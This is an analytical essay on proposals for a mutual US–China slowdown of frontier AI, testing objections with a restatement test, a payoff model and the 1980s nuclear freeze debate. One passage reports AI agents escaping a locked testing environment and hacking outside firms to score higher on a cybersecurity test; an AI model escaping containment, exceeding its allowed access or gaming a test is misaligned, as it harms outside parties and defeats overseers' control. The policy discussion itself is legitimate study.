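# Does an objection to slowing AI alone also count against slowing it together with China?

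## What is being proposed, and the objection it meets

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial intelligence systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Since 2023 a growing number of researchers and campaigners, joined in 2026 by the heads of several AI companies, have argued that this work should slow down or stop for a while. Neither the United States nor China wants to hold back alone, so the best-known proposals are for an agreement between the two. A common objection is that if the United States pauses, China will race ahead.

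The reply makes good sense against one country slowing down by itself, but it is much less clear how it applies to two countries slowing down together. In March 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published a satire, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, about how regularly he thinks people confuse the two cases.

### Alexander's dialogue

A supporter of a pause begins to describe a transparent agreement between America and China that both could enforce. The opponent interrupts to say that America can't pause unilaterally because China would destroy it. The supporter explains that he means a negotiated pause on both sides. The opponent replies that China will race ahead while America unilaterally pauses. The opponent speaks ten times and makes the same point each time.

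What the supporter offers in between is more useful than the joke. He tries to guess what is really bothering the opponent, and in doing so he names the objections that he would be glad to debate:

- **China might not agree.** The supporter admits that its agreement is not obvious. He points to low-level talks with Chinese scientists and to concern that Xi Jinping has voiced, and he argues that the side losing a race has more reason to stop it. Failing that, the two governments could prepare a framework now and use it after a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to change minds in both capitals.
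- **China might sign and then cheat.** His answer is that each country would monitor the other's data centres, which he thinks would intrude less than past nuclear monitoring did.
- **A pause might throw away the benefits of AI, or harden into a permanent ban.** He suggests that the two countries agree beforehand on red lines that start the pause and green lines that end it.
- **A pause might hurt the economy by taking away the chatbots people already use.** Here he separates training, which produces a new model, from inference, which is the running of an existing one. Only training would slow.

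These replies are sketches. On monitoring, for instance, the supporter says that "the math mostly works out" but shows none of it. The opponent is invented and Alexander quotes no actual hawk, so the dialogue is no evidence of how often real critics make this mistake. Alexander also writes in *Introducing Plan A* that some of his own text went into one of the proposals he is defending. Not all critics argue like his opponent. *Silly* (2026), a blog post hostile to any AI agreement with Beijing, asks how Washington would enforce such a deal and how it would detect a violation before suffering the consequences. These questions are about an agreement that China has signed, and they deserve an answer on those terms.

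Alexander also makes a factual claim, through his supporter: "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" He backs it with quotations from the campaign group PauseAI, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher David Krueger, and he asks anyone who disagrees to say who they think wants one. The claim is largely right about those three, though PauseAI's proposal supports it less well than the line he quotes from the group.

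### Why slow frontier AI, and why these two countries

Much of the worry concerns AI that builds AI. Connor Martin (2026), in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes self-improving models as ones that would use their own capabilities to build their successors and no longer depend on human adjustments. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. Martin argues that if such models became more capable than their designers, the designers would by definition have lost the ability to impose their will on them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, believes that recursive self-improvement has begun. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI.

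His other reason is an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet, and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they did it to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet.

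Slowing down helps only if somebody uses the time. Amodei says he saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He now thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment (the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. But Semafor reports that AI accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, dismiss the idea that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity. If they are right, there is little reason to slow down, with or without China.

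The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at about 5 percent. These are round figures from an opinion article, but they are consistent with The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which describes American and Chinese companies as far ahead in frontier models. An agreement between the two governments would therefore cover about nine tenths of the hardware. The remaining tenth matters more the longer an agreement lasts, which is why several of the proposals start with two countries and later extend to all countries.

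The split between the two is also uneven, at five to one. A leading country that stops advancing could lose some of its advantage to the country behind it.

### One-sided, mutual and verified restraint

Restraint means any deliberate limit on how fast or how far frontier AI develops, from a speed limit to a full halt. Pacing is the milder kind, in which capabilities keep growing but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. A pause stops the growth for a time. Martin attributes AI companies' preference for pacing to a certain fatalism. On this view, somebody will eventually invent whatever can be invented, so an indefinite pause is impractical and the most one can hope for is to slow development enough to get the safeguards right.

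Suppose the US government forbids American companies to train any model above a certain size. It could impose this same limit in three ways, which differ in whom the limit binds and on what conditions. If the order stands whatever China does, it is *one-sided*, or unilateral, *restraint*. If the order takes effect when China issues the same one, and lapses if China's lapses, it is *mutual restraint*, in which each side holds back on condition that the other does. If the two governments have also agreed on ways to check each other, such as inspectors in data centres or devices that report where advanced chips are, it is *verified restraint*.

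*Conflation*, the fault that Alexander satirises, is answering a proposal for mutual restraint with an objection that holds only against one-sided restraint.

A *breakout* is an advance by one party, secret or open, while the other still keeps to the agreement. *Catch-up time* is the time a follower needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. The *response window* is the time a complying country has to detect a breakout and act before it loses its position. In a hypothetical case, America is nine months ahead when both countries stop. If China breaks out at its old speed and America notices after three months, America has six months left to protest, retaliate or resume training. If America alone had stopped, China would have begun closing the nine-month gap on the first day without breaking any agreement, so there would have been no breakout to detect.

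The "China will race ahead" objection is a strong one. The Cairo Review describes many American policymakers and think tanks as seeing a zero-sum contest, in which whoever first reaches something like artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) will turn it into strategic advantage. If they are right and China intends to continue, an American pause gives up the American lead and leaves the first such system to a rival government. The pause may not even make anyone safer, since the dangerous system still arrives a little later, from developers whom American safety researchers cannot influence.

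People who want a pause accept most of this. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* warns that if one country pauses, others will continue, and that the first general AI might then come from an uncooperative actor, which the group expects to be a bad outcome. At least on this point, the disagreement is about what follows: hawks conclude that America should not slow down, while PauseAI concludes that the others must stop too.

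American AI companies have the same problem among themselves. Martin calls it a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by cooperating but each fears that the other will exploit its cooperation. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. The heads of both could still consistently call for a slowdown in September 2026, because each was offering to slow down together while declining to do so alone. The companies' situation differs from that of states in one important way, which is that a single government can compel both companies, while no authority can compel both the United States and China. A deal between the two countries therefore has to provide its own assurance, through inspection and the threat that the other side will start again.

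### What the campaigners ask for

A proposal for restraint must specify who moves first and on what condition, how the parties check each other's compliance, and how the restraint ends or a party can withdraw.

PauseAI (2024) wrote the fullest of the campaigners' texts. The group wants all members of the United Nations to sign a treaty, and a new agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. The agency would have to approve new training runs above a certain size and the deployment of models. It would allow training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, only if their safety can be guaranteed. A system counts as more powerful if it has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or has capabilities that its developers expect to exceed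 GPT-4's. To check compliance, the group lists tracking specialised chips, inspecting data centres, chip factories and AI developers, monitoring energy use, using financial intelligence and rewarding whistleblowers. It argues that this can work because so few firms make up the supply chain for AI chips.

Training would resume when somebody can build such systems safely and under strong democratic control. PauseAI accepts that this may never happen. The proposal has rules for resuming training but no procedure for a single country to withdraw. This is a real gap, because a government that doubts its rival's good faith will want to know what it may do, and how soon, without itself breaking the agreement.

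Alexander leaves out an earlier sentence in which PauseAI calls for one-sided restraint, saying that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", especially the United States, or California. The group then says a global pause is needed because no country can be expected to give up its competitive advantage for long if others do not do the same. The next version, PauseAI (2025), drops GPT-4 from its headline demand but keeps both statements. So the fair reading is that PauseAI mainly wants a treaty but would also welcome an American pause without one. A critic who attacks the American pause is attacking something PauseAI asks for, but has not yet given a reason to reject the treaty.

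Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, and his co-author Nate Soares are stricter about the condition. In the passage from their book that Alexander quotes, the goal is for enough major powers to "express willingness to halt the suicide race, worldwide", so that no country loses by agreeing to stop. A government would first announce that it would stop if others did, but it would not have to stop until enough others had said the same. Yudkowsky and Soares insist that they do not want any country to cease AI research alone and fall behind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the institute where both work, covers who would police the halt and how long it would last, which could be decades.

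Krueger, the keynote speaker at a round of protests for an AI pause, describes the proposal in three stages. Company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do the same, and then the pause becomes international. He adds that the United States does not pause unilaterally at any stage. He says he campaigns in America because China has already shown more interest in slowing down and regulating.

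The scheme depends mostly on the word "conditional", which is undefined in the short version. On the natural reading, each party promises to stop once the other named parties stop, and is free to start again if any of them does. Such a promise is easy to make, but it is worth little unless everyone can tell whether the condition still holds, and the three stages contain nothing on how they would find out.

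### The employees' letter

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, is the most cautious of these documents. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories a day later, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The letter starts from the companies' own belief that they could be close to automating AI research.

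MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that the signatories urge Washington to support international work on the technical means and rules that governments would need to deliberately pace automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. By signing, they were not asking America or anyone else to slow down in July 2026. The first step is research and preparation. A country that completes this work has some means of checking on other countries and has given up no capability.

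Think tanks have since tried to turn the request into policy. The Institute for Progress (IFP), based in Washington, reads the letter as a call to build the capacity for pacing through international coordination. It recommends that the American government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. The Center for American Progress argues that such a dialogue requires mutual self-interest but not mutual trust. It also thinks that important groups may not take up the subject until one of the two governments signals that pacing is at least a possibility. One government may therefore have to raise the subject first, but it can take that diplomatic step without slowing its own AI development.

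### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the most detailed timetable, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents its scenario, "Plan A", as a recommendation, not a prediction, though the group thinks it plausible enough to aim for. In this scenario, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would arrive in 2030 without decisive action by Washington and Beijing, but their action delays it until 2040.

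Under Plan A, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. For some years they let AI advance only as far as the level of top human experts. They then pause from 2035 to 2040 and use the time to work on alignment and safety. The post *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as essentially an arms control deal, in which the United States agrees to regulate frontier AI jointly with China so that neither has to worry about the other cutting corners and racing ahead. This requires each side to see what the other is doing, so the two share data about their research and development.

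This is a fairly pure form of mutual and verified restraint, since the limit binds both countries from the start. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports that the authors call a complete and permanent stop "Plan S" and prefer a treaty under which research on aligning and controlling AI continues.

The group's own timeline puts the agreement only a year before superintelligence would otherwise exist. That leaves little time for delays in the negotiations, and if superintelligence arrives a year or two sooner than forecast, the agreement will come too late. This is one reason people who like Plan A look for something to do earlier. The same group, the AI Futures Project, has also written *How to pace the US frontier*, a plan for slowing American companies alone. It is a one-sided measure, like the moratorium on new data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez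 have proposed.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's essay attracted more attention than any of these. It is also the easiest to misjudge, because he recommends three different steps and China is a party to only one. He says the steps need not come strictly in order.

**Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess both finished models and the training process. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei (2026) reported in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the work had begun. This unilateral commitment barely restrains Anthropic, because a company with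 embedded evaluators can train as fast as before. Its value lies in helping to verify any later promise about pace, for which Amodei considers it the key step.

Under **democratic coordination**, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support, because competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree on how fast to develop their products. The restraint would be mutual among the companies but one-sided towards China, since the democracies would slow down regardless of what China did.

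Amodei recognises this difficulty. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible", so that they have room to pace their development. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the means he backs: restrictions on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation, which is training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. He would make room for the slowdown by slowing China too, without its consent. The objection that China will race ahead is a fair one to raise against this plan, and his reply depends on how well export controls work.

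**Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", and take seriously the problem of verifying compliance. Amodei ranks the possible agreements with China by difficulty. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion article by Aditya Sinha, counts four levels and describes three of them:

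- At the bottom is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.
- The third level (Sinha does not name the second) is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei's model for it is SALT, the American–Soviet agreements of the 1970s that capped the number of long-range missiles.
- At the top is a full pause.

Amodei acknowledges that the upper levels are not close. According to TechRadar, he calls an agreement on a global pause unlikely, and *Silly* quotes him as expecting a speed limit to be "very difficult" because of AI's military uses. Sinha thinks even that is too hopeful. He writes that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks exactly the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes.

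By November Amodei was describing this last step as coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, and gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. The first reason counts against an American pause, but would need some further argument to count against a pause that China also kept, for example that China would cheat. The other two count against any pause. Amodei carefully separates one-sided from global steps elsewhere, but here he puts both kinds of reason into one sentence.

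The essay also met resistance in America. As The New Indian Express reports, President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", and the investor David Sacks replied that the leading companies don't need permission to slow down.

| Proposal | Who moves first | On what condition | How the parties check | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI, treaty | All UN members together | Others sign too | International agency, chip tracking, inspections | When safety can be guaranteed, perhaps never |
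| PauseAI, national pause | Any country, the US especially | None | National authorities | Same test of safety |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Governments that declare willingness to halt | Enough major powers declare it | Left to a separate draft treaty | Possibly after decades |
| Krueger | Company leaders, then the US and China | The others pause too | Not specified | Lapses if others resume (implied) |
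| "Pacing the Frontier" | US government, by supporting work on tools | None, as nobody slows yet | The tools are the request | Nothing to leave |
| Plan A | US and China together, 2029 | Joint regulation | Shared research data | Restart in 2040 |
| Amodei, evaluators | Anthropic | None | Outside staff inside the company | Voluntary pledge |
| Amodei, democracies | Companies in democratic countries | Other such companies join, China not required | Embedded evaluators | When safeguards catch up |
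| Amodei, global | Democracies and China | Each side accepts the same limit | Amodei treats it as a serious challenge | Depends on the level |

The proposals differ most in what the United States would lose if it moved first and China never reciprocated. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's scheme, or Krueger's, it would lose only some diplomatic effort, because the promises would never take effect. Under the employees' letter, it would have paid for tools it did not use. Plan A would not start. Amodei's coordination among democracies would use up part of the US lead, and how much would depend on how long the slowdown lasted and how far export controls held China back. An immediate national pause of the kind PauseAI recommends would put the whole lead at risk if it went on long enough.

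## How to tell which kind of restraint an objection is aimed at

An objection can be strong against one of these proposals and irrelevant to another. "China will race ahead" is a serious objection to PauseAI's call for an immediate American pause, but not yet to the treaty the group mainly wants. A short test can distinguish the two cases.

### The restatement test

A proposal is one-sided if its American limit stays in force even when China does not accept the same one. The objection to slowing down alone applies to such a proposal, and the proposal's supporters have to explain why doing so is worth the risk.

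If the proposed limit is conditional on China doing the same, a reader can test an objection by adding the words "and China, under inspection, does the same" and checking whether it still gives a reason against the proposal. "If we pause, China will race ahead" becomes "If we pause, and China, under inspection, does the same, China will race ahead". This contradicts itself, so the original objection was about America pausing alone.

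The objection "If we pause, patients will wait longer for new medicines" applies equally to a joint pause, since patients would wait just as long if China paused too. Someone who says that China would never sign, or that inspectors would never find a hidden data centre, is also objecting to a joint pause, by arguing that it would not work. The questions about enforcement and detection in *Silly* are of this second kind.

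When an objection fails the test, ask which missing premise would restore it. Several premises could restore "China will race ahead":

- Beijing would refuse to sign and Washington would pause anyway. Whether this could happen depends on how the American commitment is worded.
- Beijing would sign and cheat, and Washington would find out too late. This depends on how good the monitoring is and how fast America could respond.
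- Both countries would comply, but China would spend the pause building chip factories and power stations and would pull ahead once it ended. This depends on what the agreement leaves unrestricted.

All three are respectable arguments, but they need different evidence. A senator with thirty seconds of television time may leave out the premise that China cheats because he thinks everybody already knows it. An objection that fails the test therefore has a gap, but the speaker isn't necessarily confused. It is fair to accuse a critic of conflating unilateral and mutual restraint when the critic knows that the proposal is mutual and still offers no premise that extends the objection to it, as the opponent does in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*.

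Supporters also have a duty to use the words "under inspection" only when their proposal includes an inspection plan that could work. Krueger's scheme, for example, leaves the checking unspecified, so the accurate restatement is "and China promises to do the same". A critic can reasonably answer that China would promise and then race ahead.

### Four outcomes seen from one country

The added words matter so much because they change which outcomes the objector is comparing. Each country can either hold back or advance, so there are four possible outcomes. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, labels them with letters and gives them illustrative values, which here stand for how good each outcome is for the United States.

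| | China holds back | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | C, both restrain: 2.5 | S, the US restrains alone: 0.6 |
| US advances | T, the US advances alone: 3.2 | R, both race: 1.0 |

The order of the values matters more than their size. Whatever China does, America does better by advancing. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if China holds back, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if China advances. If China ranks its own outcomes the same way, both countries advance and get 1.0, though each would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Martin sees between the AI companies.

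The objection "China will race ahead" assumes that China advances. America can then choose only between the two outcomes in the right-hand column, slowing alone (S) and racing (R), and R is better. That reasoning is correct, but a mutual agreement is an attempt to move both countries from R, at the bottom right of the table, to C, at the top left, where both slow down. The main comparison for an agreement is therefore between C and R. S is still a risk, because America might believe that it is in C when China has already started racing again and moved them to S.

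A hawk would most like T, in which America advances and China does not. An agreement is unlikely to produce T, because it is the worst outcome for China. Export controls can slow China without its consent, but China would still be racing, so the controls produce a version of R in which America has a larger lead. A hawk who thinks the controls work very well might therefore prefer R to C. This is a real argument against mutual restraint, but anyone who makes it must also explain why a fast race would not end with the winner losing control of its own AI systems.

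### When an agreement beats racing

Suppose the United States offers China an agreement. With probability p it holds, and America gets C. With probability u China breaches it and America fails to respond in time, which leaves America with S. In all other cases America ends up racing after all, either because China refused to sign or because America caught a breach early and resumed its own work. It then gets R. The expected value of making the offer is

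pC + uS + (1 − p − u)R

Racing from the start is worth R. The offer is better if its expected value is above R, and subtracting R from both sides leaves

p(C − R) > u(R − S)

The left side is America's gain if the agreement works, multiplied by the chance that it works. The right side is America's loss if China gets away with a breach, multiplied by the chance that it does. This condition follows arithmetically from the four outcomes. It is not Gan's condition, which also includes the cost of monitoring.

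With Gan's values, C − R is 1.5 and R − S is 0.4, so p must exceed about 0.27u. If the chance of an unanswered breach is 30 percent, the agreement needs only an 8 percent chance of holding. A hawk should object to the values that produce such a low threshold. Gan sets S at 0.6 and R at 1.0, which makes an unanswered breach only a little worse than racing. Someone who believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the other would set S much lower.

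If S is −10, then R − S is 11, and p, the chance that the agreement holds, must exceed about 7.3 times u, the chance of an unanswered breach. That means p must now be above about 37 percent if u is 5 percent, and above about 73 percent if u is 10 percent. The hawk and the supporter may therefore agree about how China is likely to behave and still disagree about the agreement, because they differ on how bad it would be to lose.

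If C is below R, no value of p is high enough, because the left side is then negative or zero, while the right side is never negative as long as S is worse than R. This is the view of someone who thinks the medicines and growth lost to a pause would outweigh the reduction in risk, so even perfect inspections would not change their mind.

| Values for the US | The offer beats racing if | Highest u it can bear when p + u = 1 |
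|---|---|---|
| C = 2.5, R = 1.0, S = 0.6 | p > 0.27u | 79 percent |
| C = 2.5, R = 1.0, S = −10 | p > 7.3u | 12 percent |
| C = 0.8, R = 1.0, S = 0.6 | Never | None |

In the last column, China is certain to sign and America never catches a breach in time, so the agreement either holds or fails badly.

Nobody has measured any of these values, and the condition can't settle whether a real agreement would be a good idea, but it helps show which disagreements matter. For example, it does not depend on whether China would refuse, because America would then race as it would have done anyway. The objection that China would not agree therefore shows that the offer is futile, but not that it is dangerous.

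This assumes that America can return to the race as strong as it left, which is doubtful. Companies may have lost researchers or cancelled data centres by then. If a failed attempt leaves America worse off by k than if it had raced throughout, the right side needs an extra term, k(1 − p − u). With Gan's values and a 10 percent chance of an unanswered breach, setting k at 0.2 raises the necessary p from about 3 percent to about 13 percent. An attempt that fails at the negotiating table should do little harm if America keeps working while it talks, but one that fails after two years of pausing could do much more.

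A hawk who wants to defeat a mutual proposal therefore has to show at least one of three things: that the agreement is unobtainable, so pursuing it would waste time or strength America needs; that an unanswered breach is too likely, or so costly that even a small chance of it is too much; or that America would be worse off if both countries complied than if both raced. "China will race ahead" doesn't establish any of these by itself. It means only that slowing alone (S) is worse for America than both countries racing (R), which the condition already assumes.

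### The nuclear freeze as a test case

In the early 1980s, Americans had a similar argument about whether the United States and the Soviet Union should both stop building nuclear weapons. Critics of the proposed freeze sometimes called its supporters unilateral disarmers. The main texts on both sides survive, so readers can check what the campaign asked for and which objections addressed that proposal.

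The nuclear freeze began as a one-sided proposal. In 1979 several American peace groups were promoting a moratorium on the production and deployment of nuclear weapons by the United States. Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, recounts that the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg told them the great majority of Americans would agree with them if they made the moratorium bilateral. She later told Time, in *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people". Her argument was about winning public support, but the change was also one of substance, because the new proposal would not bind the United States unless it also bound the Soviet Union.

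Forsberg's 1980 "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" proposed "a mutual freeze" by the United States and the Soviet Union. Both countries would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with missiles and new planes whose main purpose was to carry them. On 10 March 1982, Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution based on the same idea. It called for the two countries to "decide when and how to achieve a mutual and verifiable freeze" and then negotiate reductions (full text in the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*). California's ballot measure of November 1982 also called for a halt that both sides could check.

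By the restatement test, all of these are proposals for mutual restraint, and the resolution and the ballot measure make verification a condition. They also had wide public support. In an AP/NBC poll of April 1982, 74 percent supported a bilateral, verifiable freeze and 18 percent opposed it. Freeze measures passed in 25 of the 28 state and local votes held that November. Support in Congress was weaker. The House narrowly rejected a freeze resolution in August 1982, 204 to 202, and passed a heavily amended one in May 1983. The Senate voted 58 to 40 to set the freeze aside in October 1983.

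### Who called it unilateral

Two columns on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly come closest to the confusion that Alexander satirises. *Nuclear Freeze Rehash of Rather Red Than Dead* says that "unilateral-disarmament advocates" had no need to demonstrate in the two decades before Reagan because the US government had already frozen its weapons in 1961. *Fallacies of the Freeze People* describes the petitions as asking the United States to announce a freeze and negotiate a treaty afterwards, but in Forsberg's text the United States and the Soviet Union both adopt the freeze.

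The second column has some basis for the charge, since it quotes the campaigners as suggesting that "either" country could begin with "unilateral" steps to show "good faith". Such steps are one-sided, even if small, and it is fair to object to them. But a supporter could drop them and keep the freeze, so this objection does not count against the freeze itself.

The charge rested on a claim that America had recently held back and the Soviet Union had not. According to *Fallacies of the Freeze People*, America closed its Minuteman missile production line, held its fleet of missile submarines at 41 and cancelled the B-1 bomber, while the Soviet Union deployed four new intercontinental missiles and increased its submarines to 84. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) counts three new or significantly upgraded American strategic missiles since 1971 and at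 least nineteen Soviet ones. It asks why the Soviet Union did not stop when America did.

These figures come from opponents of the freeze. If they are right, they are good evidence about S, the outcome in which America holds back alone. They are little evidence about C, because America had not held back under an agreement that also bound the Soviet Union to stop building. They are relevant to the risk of a breach, since a government that took advantage of its rival's restraint once may try to do so again under a treaty. A hawk could therefore use the record to argue for a higher u.

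The Heritage Foundation's report also uses the phrase "unilateral nuclear disarmament", but in response to some Catholic bishops and Protestant leaders who had argued that it is immoral even to threaten to use nuclear weapons. The report says this premise would require America to give up its weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. That seems right, since a threat that is wrong in itself does not become acceptable because the other side makes it too. But this criticizes only one argument for the freeze, and most freeze supporters did not need that argument. The report concedes in a footnote that most of them did not necessarily want total nuclear disarmament, although it claims that many of the campaign's leaders did. Its main practical objections, which concern the military balance, verification and later reductions, are to a freeze on both sides.

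The best version of the charge came from the theologian Harold O. J. Brown. Christianity Today's *Reagan Courts Evangelical Clout against Nuclear Freeze* reports that he warned a convention of evangelicals in March 1983 about a freeze "that turns out to be unilateral". Brown thus accepts that the proposal is mutual but predicts that it will not stay that way. That prediction needs a reason, and the Reagan administration had one. As the National Academies summarise it, the United States would keep to a freeze because it is an open society, but nobody could be confident that the Soviet Union would keep to the parts that could not be checked. With that reason added, calling the freeze "unilateral" becomes an argument about cheating, which a supporter has to answer.

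### What Reagan objected to

In his "Evil Empire" speech to the same convention on 8 March 1983, President Reagan called the freeze "a very dangerous fraud" and warned against "simple-minded appeasement" (Reagan 1983). His specific objections all concern a freeze that both countries had agreed to, and he never used the word "unilateral", though his tone might suggest he was attacking a one-sided freeze.

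Reagan argued that a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage. He said it would reward the Soviet Union for its military buildup, block the overdue modernisation of American and allied defences, and leave ageing American forces increasingly vulnerable. Having the Soviet Union freeze too, under inspection, doesn't answer this objection. Reagan was claiming that C is below R, because even perfect Soviet compliance would leave America in a bad position.

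Whether the Soviet Union had an advantage was much disputed. Reagan claimed in March 1982 that it had a "definite margin of superiority", and The Texas Observer (1982) replied that he would struggle to justify the claim for strategic nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Freeze* (Lowenthal and Freedman, 1982), written for Congress's research service, found that each side led on some measures. America had more accurate land-based missiles and more warheads in total. The Soviet Union had more launchers, and its missiles could carry more weight and had more explosive power. The Heritage Foundation's own figures show the same split. America had about 9,000 warheads to the Soviet Union's 7,500, but Soviet missiles could carry nearly four times as much weight.

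So Reagan's argument was weak if he meant that the Soviet Union was ahead in every area. His point about ageing was better. Lowenthal and Freedman note that the Soviet force was newer, so under a freeze American systems would run into age problems sooner. Freeze supporters answered that America could replace worn-out parts, and that its last B-52 bombers, delivered in 1960–62, would remain serviceable through the 1990s.

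Other critics pointed out that Forsberg's freeze would stop new American bombers but not new Soviet air defences against them, so the same rules would affect the two countries unequally. The House addressed this by including air defences in its resolution of May 1983, although critics warned that this would make the freeze harder to negotiate and verify.

The Soviet Union had once made the same objection as Reagan, when it rejected a 1964 American proposal for a partial freeze on strategic weapons because the freeze would lock it into an inferior position. A country that believes it is behind has a reason to refuse a mutual freeze even if it trusts the inspectors. In frontier AI, this objection fits China better than the United States. An American hawk who says the United States is well ahead can't easily also complain that a freeze would lock in a Chinese advantage, unless he means an advantage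 in something the agreement doesn't limit.

**Lost bargaining incentive.** Reagan also said that a freeze "would remove any incentive for the Soviets to negotiate seriously in Geneva". He wanted both countries to halve their strategic ballistic missiles and eliminate land-based intermediate-range missiles. This objection passes the test too. It compares the freeze with a better agreement America might get by continuing to build. Including it in the break-even condition means replacing R with the value of America's best alternative, which may be a race that ends in a good treaty.

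The Heritage Foundation supports the argument with two examples. The Soviet Union accepted limits on missile defences in 1972 to prevent a more advanced American system. In early 1980 it agreed to talks about intermediate-range missiles only after NATO had committed to deploying its own. Heritage chose these examples as an opponent of the freeze, but they fit the theory. Lowenthal and Freedman report the opposing criticism that the Soviet Union could also keep building during the talks, which would make reductions harder to agree on.

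Reagan had endorsed a rival resolution, by Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner, for a mutual and verifiable freeze after both countries had cut their forces to equal levels. Lowenthal and Freedman concluded from this that the dispute was less about the idea of a freeze than about whether the freeze or the reductions should come first. In remarks printed in The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*, Reagan argued that freezing first would weaken America's case for reductions while the other side was so far ahead. His support for a later mutual freeze shows that he had not mistaken a mutual freeze for a unilateral one.

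Reagan called the proposed freeze "virtually impossible to verify" and said that an honest one would first need long negotiations over what to limit and how to check it. This objection disputes the "under inspection" part of the proposal. Lowenthal and Freedman thought that satellites and other remote monitoring could readily detect full missile tests and could probably detect new deployments, but that production and tests of separate components were difficult to monitor. A freeze on production would have required much more monitoring than earlier treaties, which had mostly limited launchers, because launchers are easier to count.

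According to the National Academies, supporters replied that a complete ban would be easier to check than a set of quotas, since any sign of production would point to a violation. They also argued that each side already had between 20,000 and 30,000 warheads, so the few that a cheat could build in secret would make no military difference. By the second argument, even if some cheating went undetected, it would do little harm, so R − S in the break-even condition would be small.

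That reply applies to AI less well than any other part of the freeze debate. A few hundred hidden warheads add little to a stockpile of 20,000, but a hidden AI project might produce a system far more capable than anything the other side has, so a single successful breach could cause an enormous loss. Supporters of an AI agreement can use the freeze campaign's arguments about inspection, but they can't assume that small violations would be harmless.

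The verification objection also seems to have improved the proposal, because it addressed what freeze supporters were actually proposing and gave them something specific to fix. In November 1982 the Heritage Foundation asked why their resolutions did not require on-site inspection. The resolution that the House passed six months later provided for it "as appropriate", though that qualifier left a lot open.

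Some of Reagan's remarks do worse on the test. He said he would agree to a freeze "if only we could freeze the Soviets' global desires". Soviet ambitions count against a mutual freeze only if we add a premise, such as that they would lead Moscow to cheat. He also claimed that foreign agents had helped to instigate the freeze movement. Forsberg replied that Reagan's main source seemed to be an article in Reader's Digest, but even a true claim about the movement's origins would not have shown whether the freeze was a good idea. Peterson (2011) argues in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* that the White House was more preoccupied with the politics of the freeze than with debating it as a policy. That may well be right, but the arguments in the speech still need an answer.

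### One-sided pressure for a mutual deal

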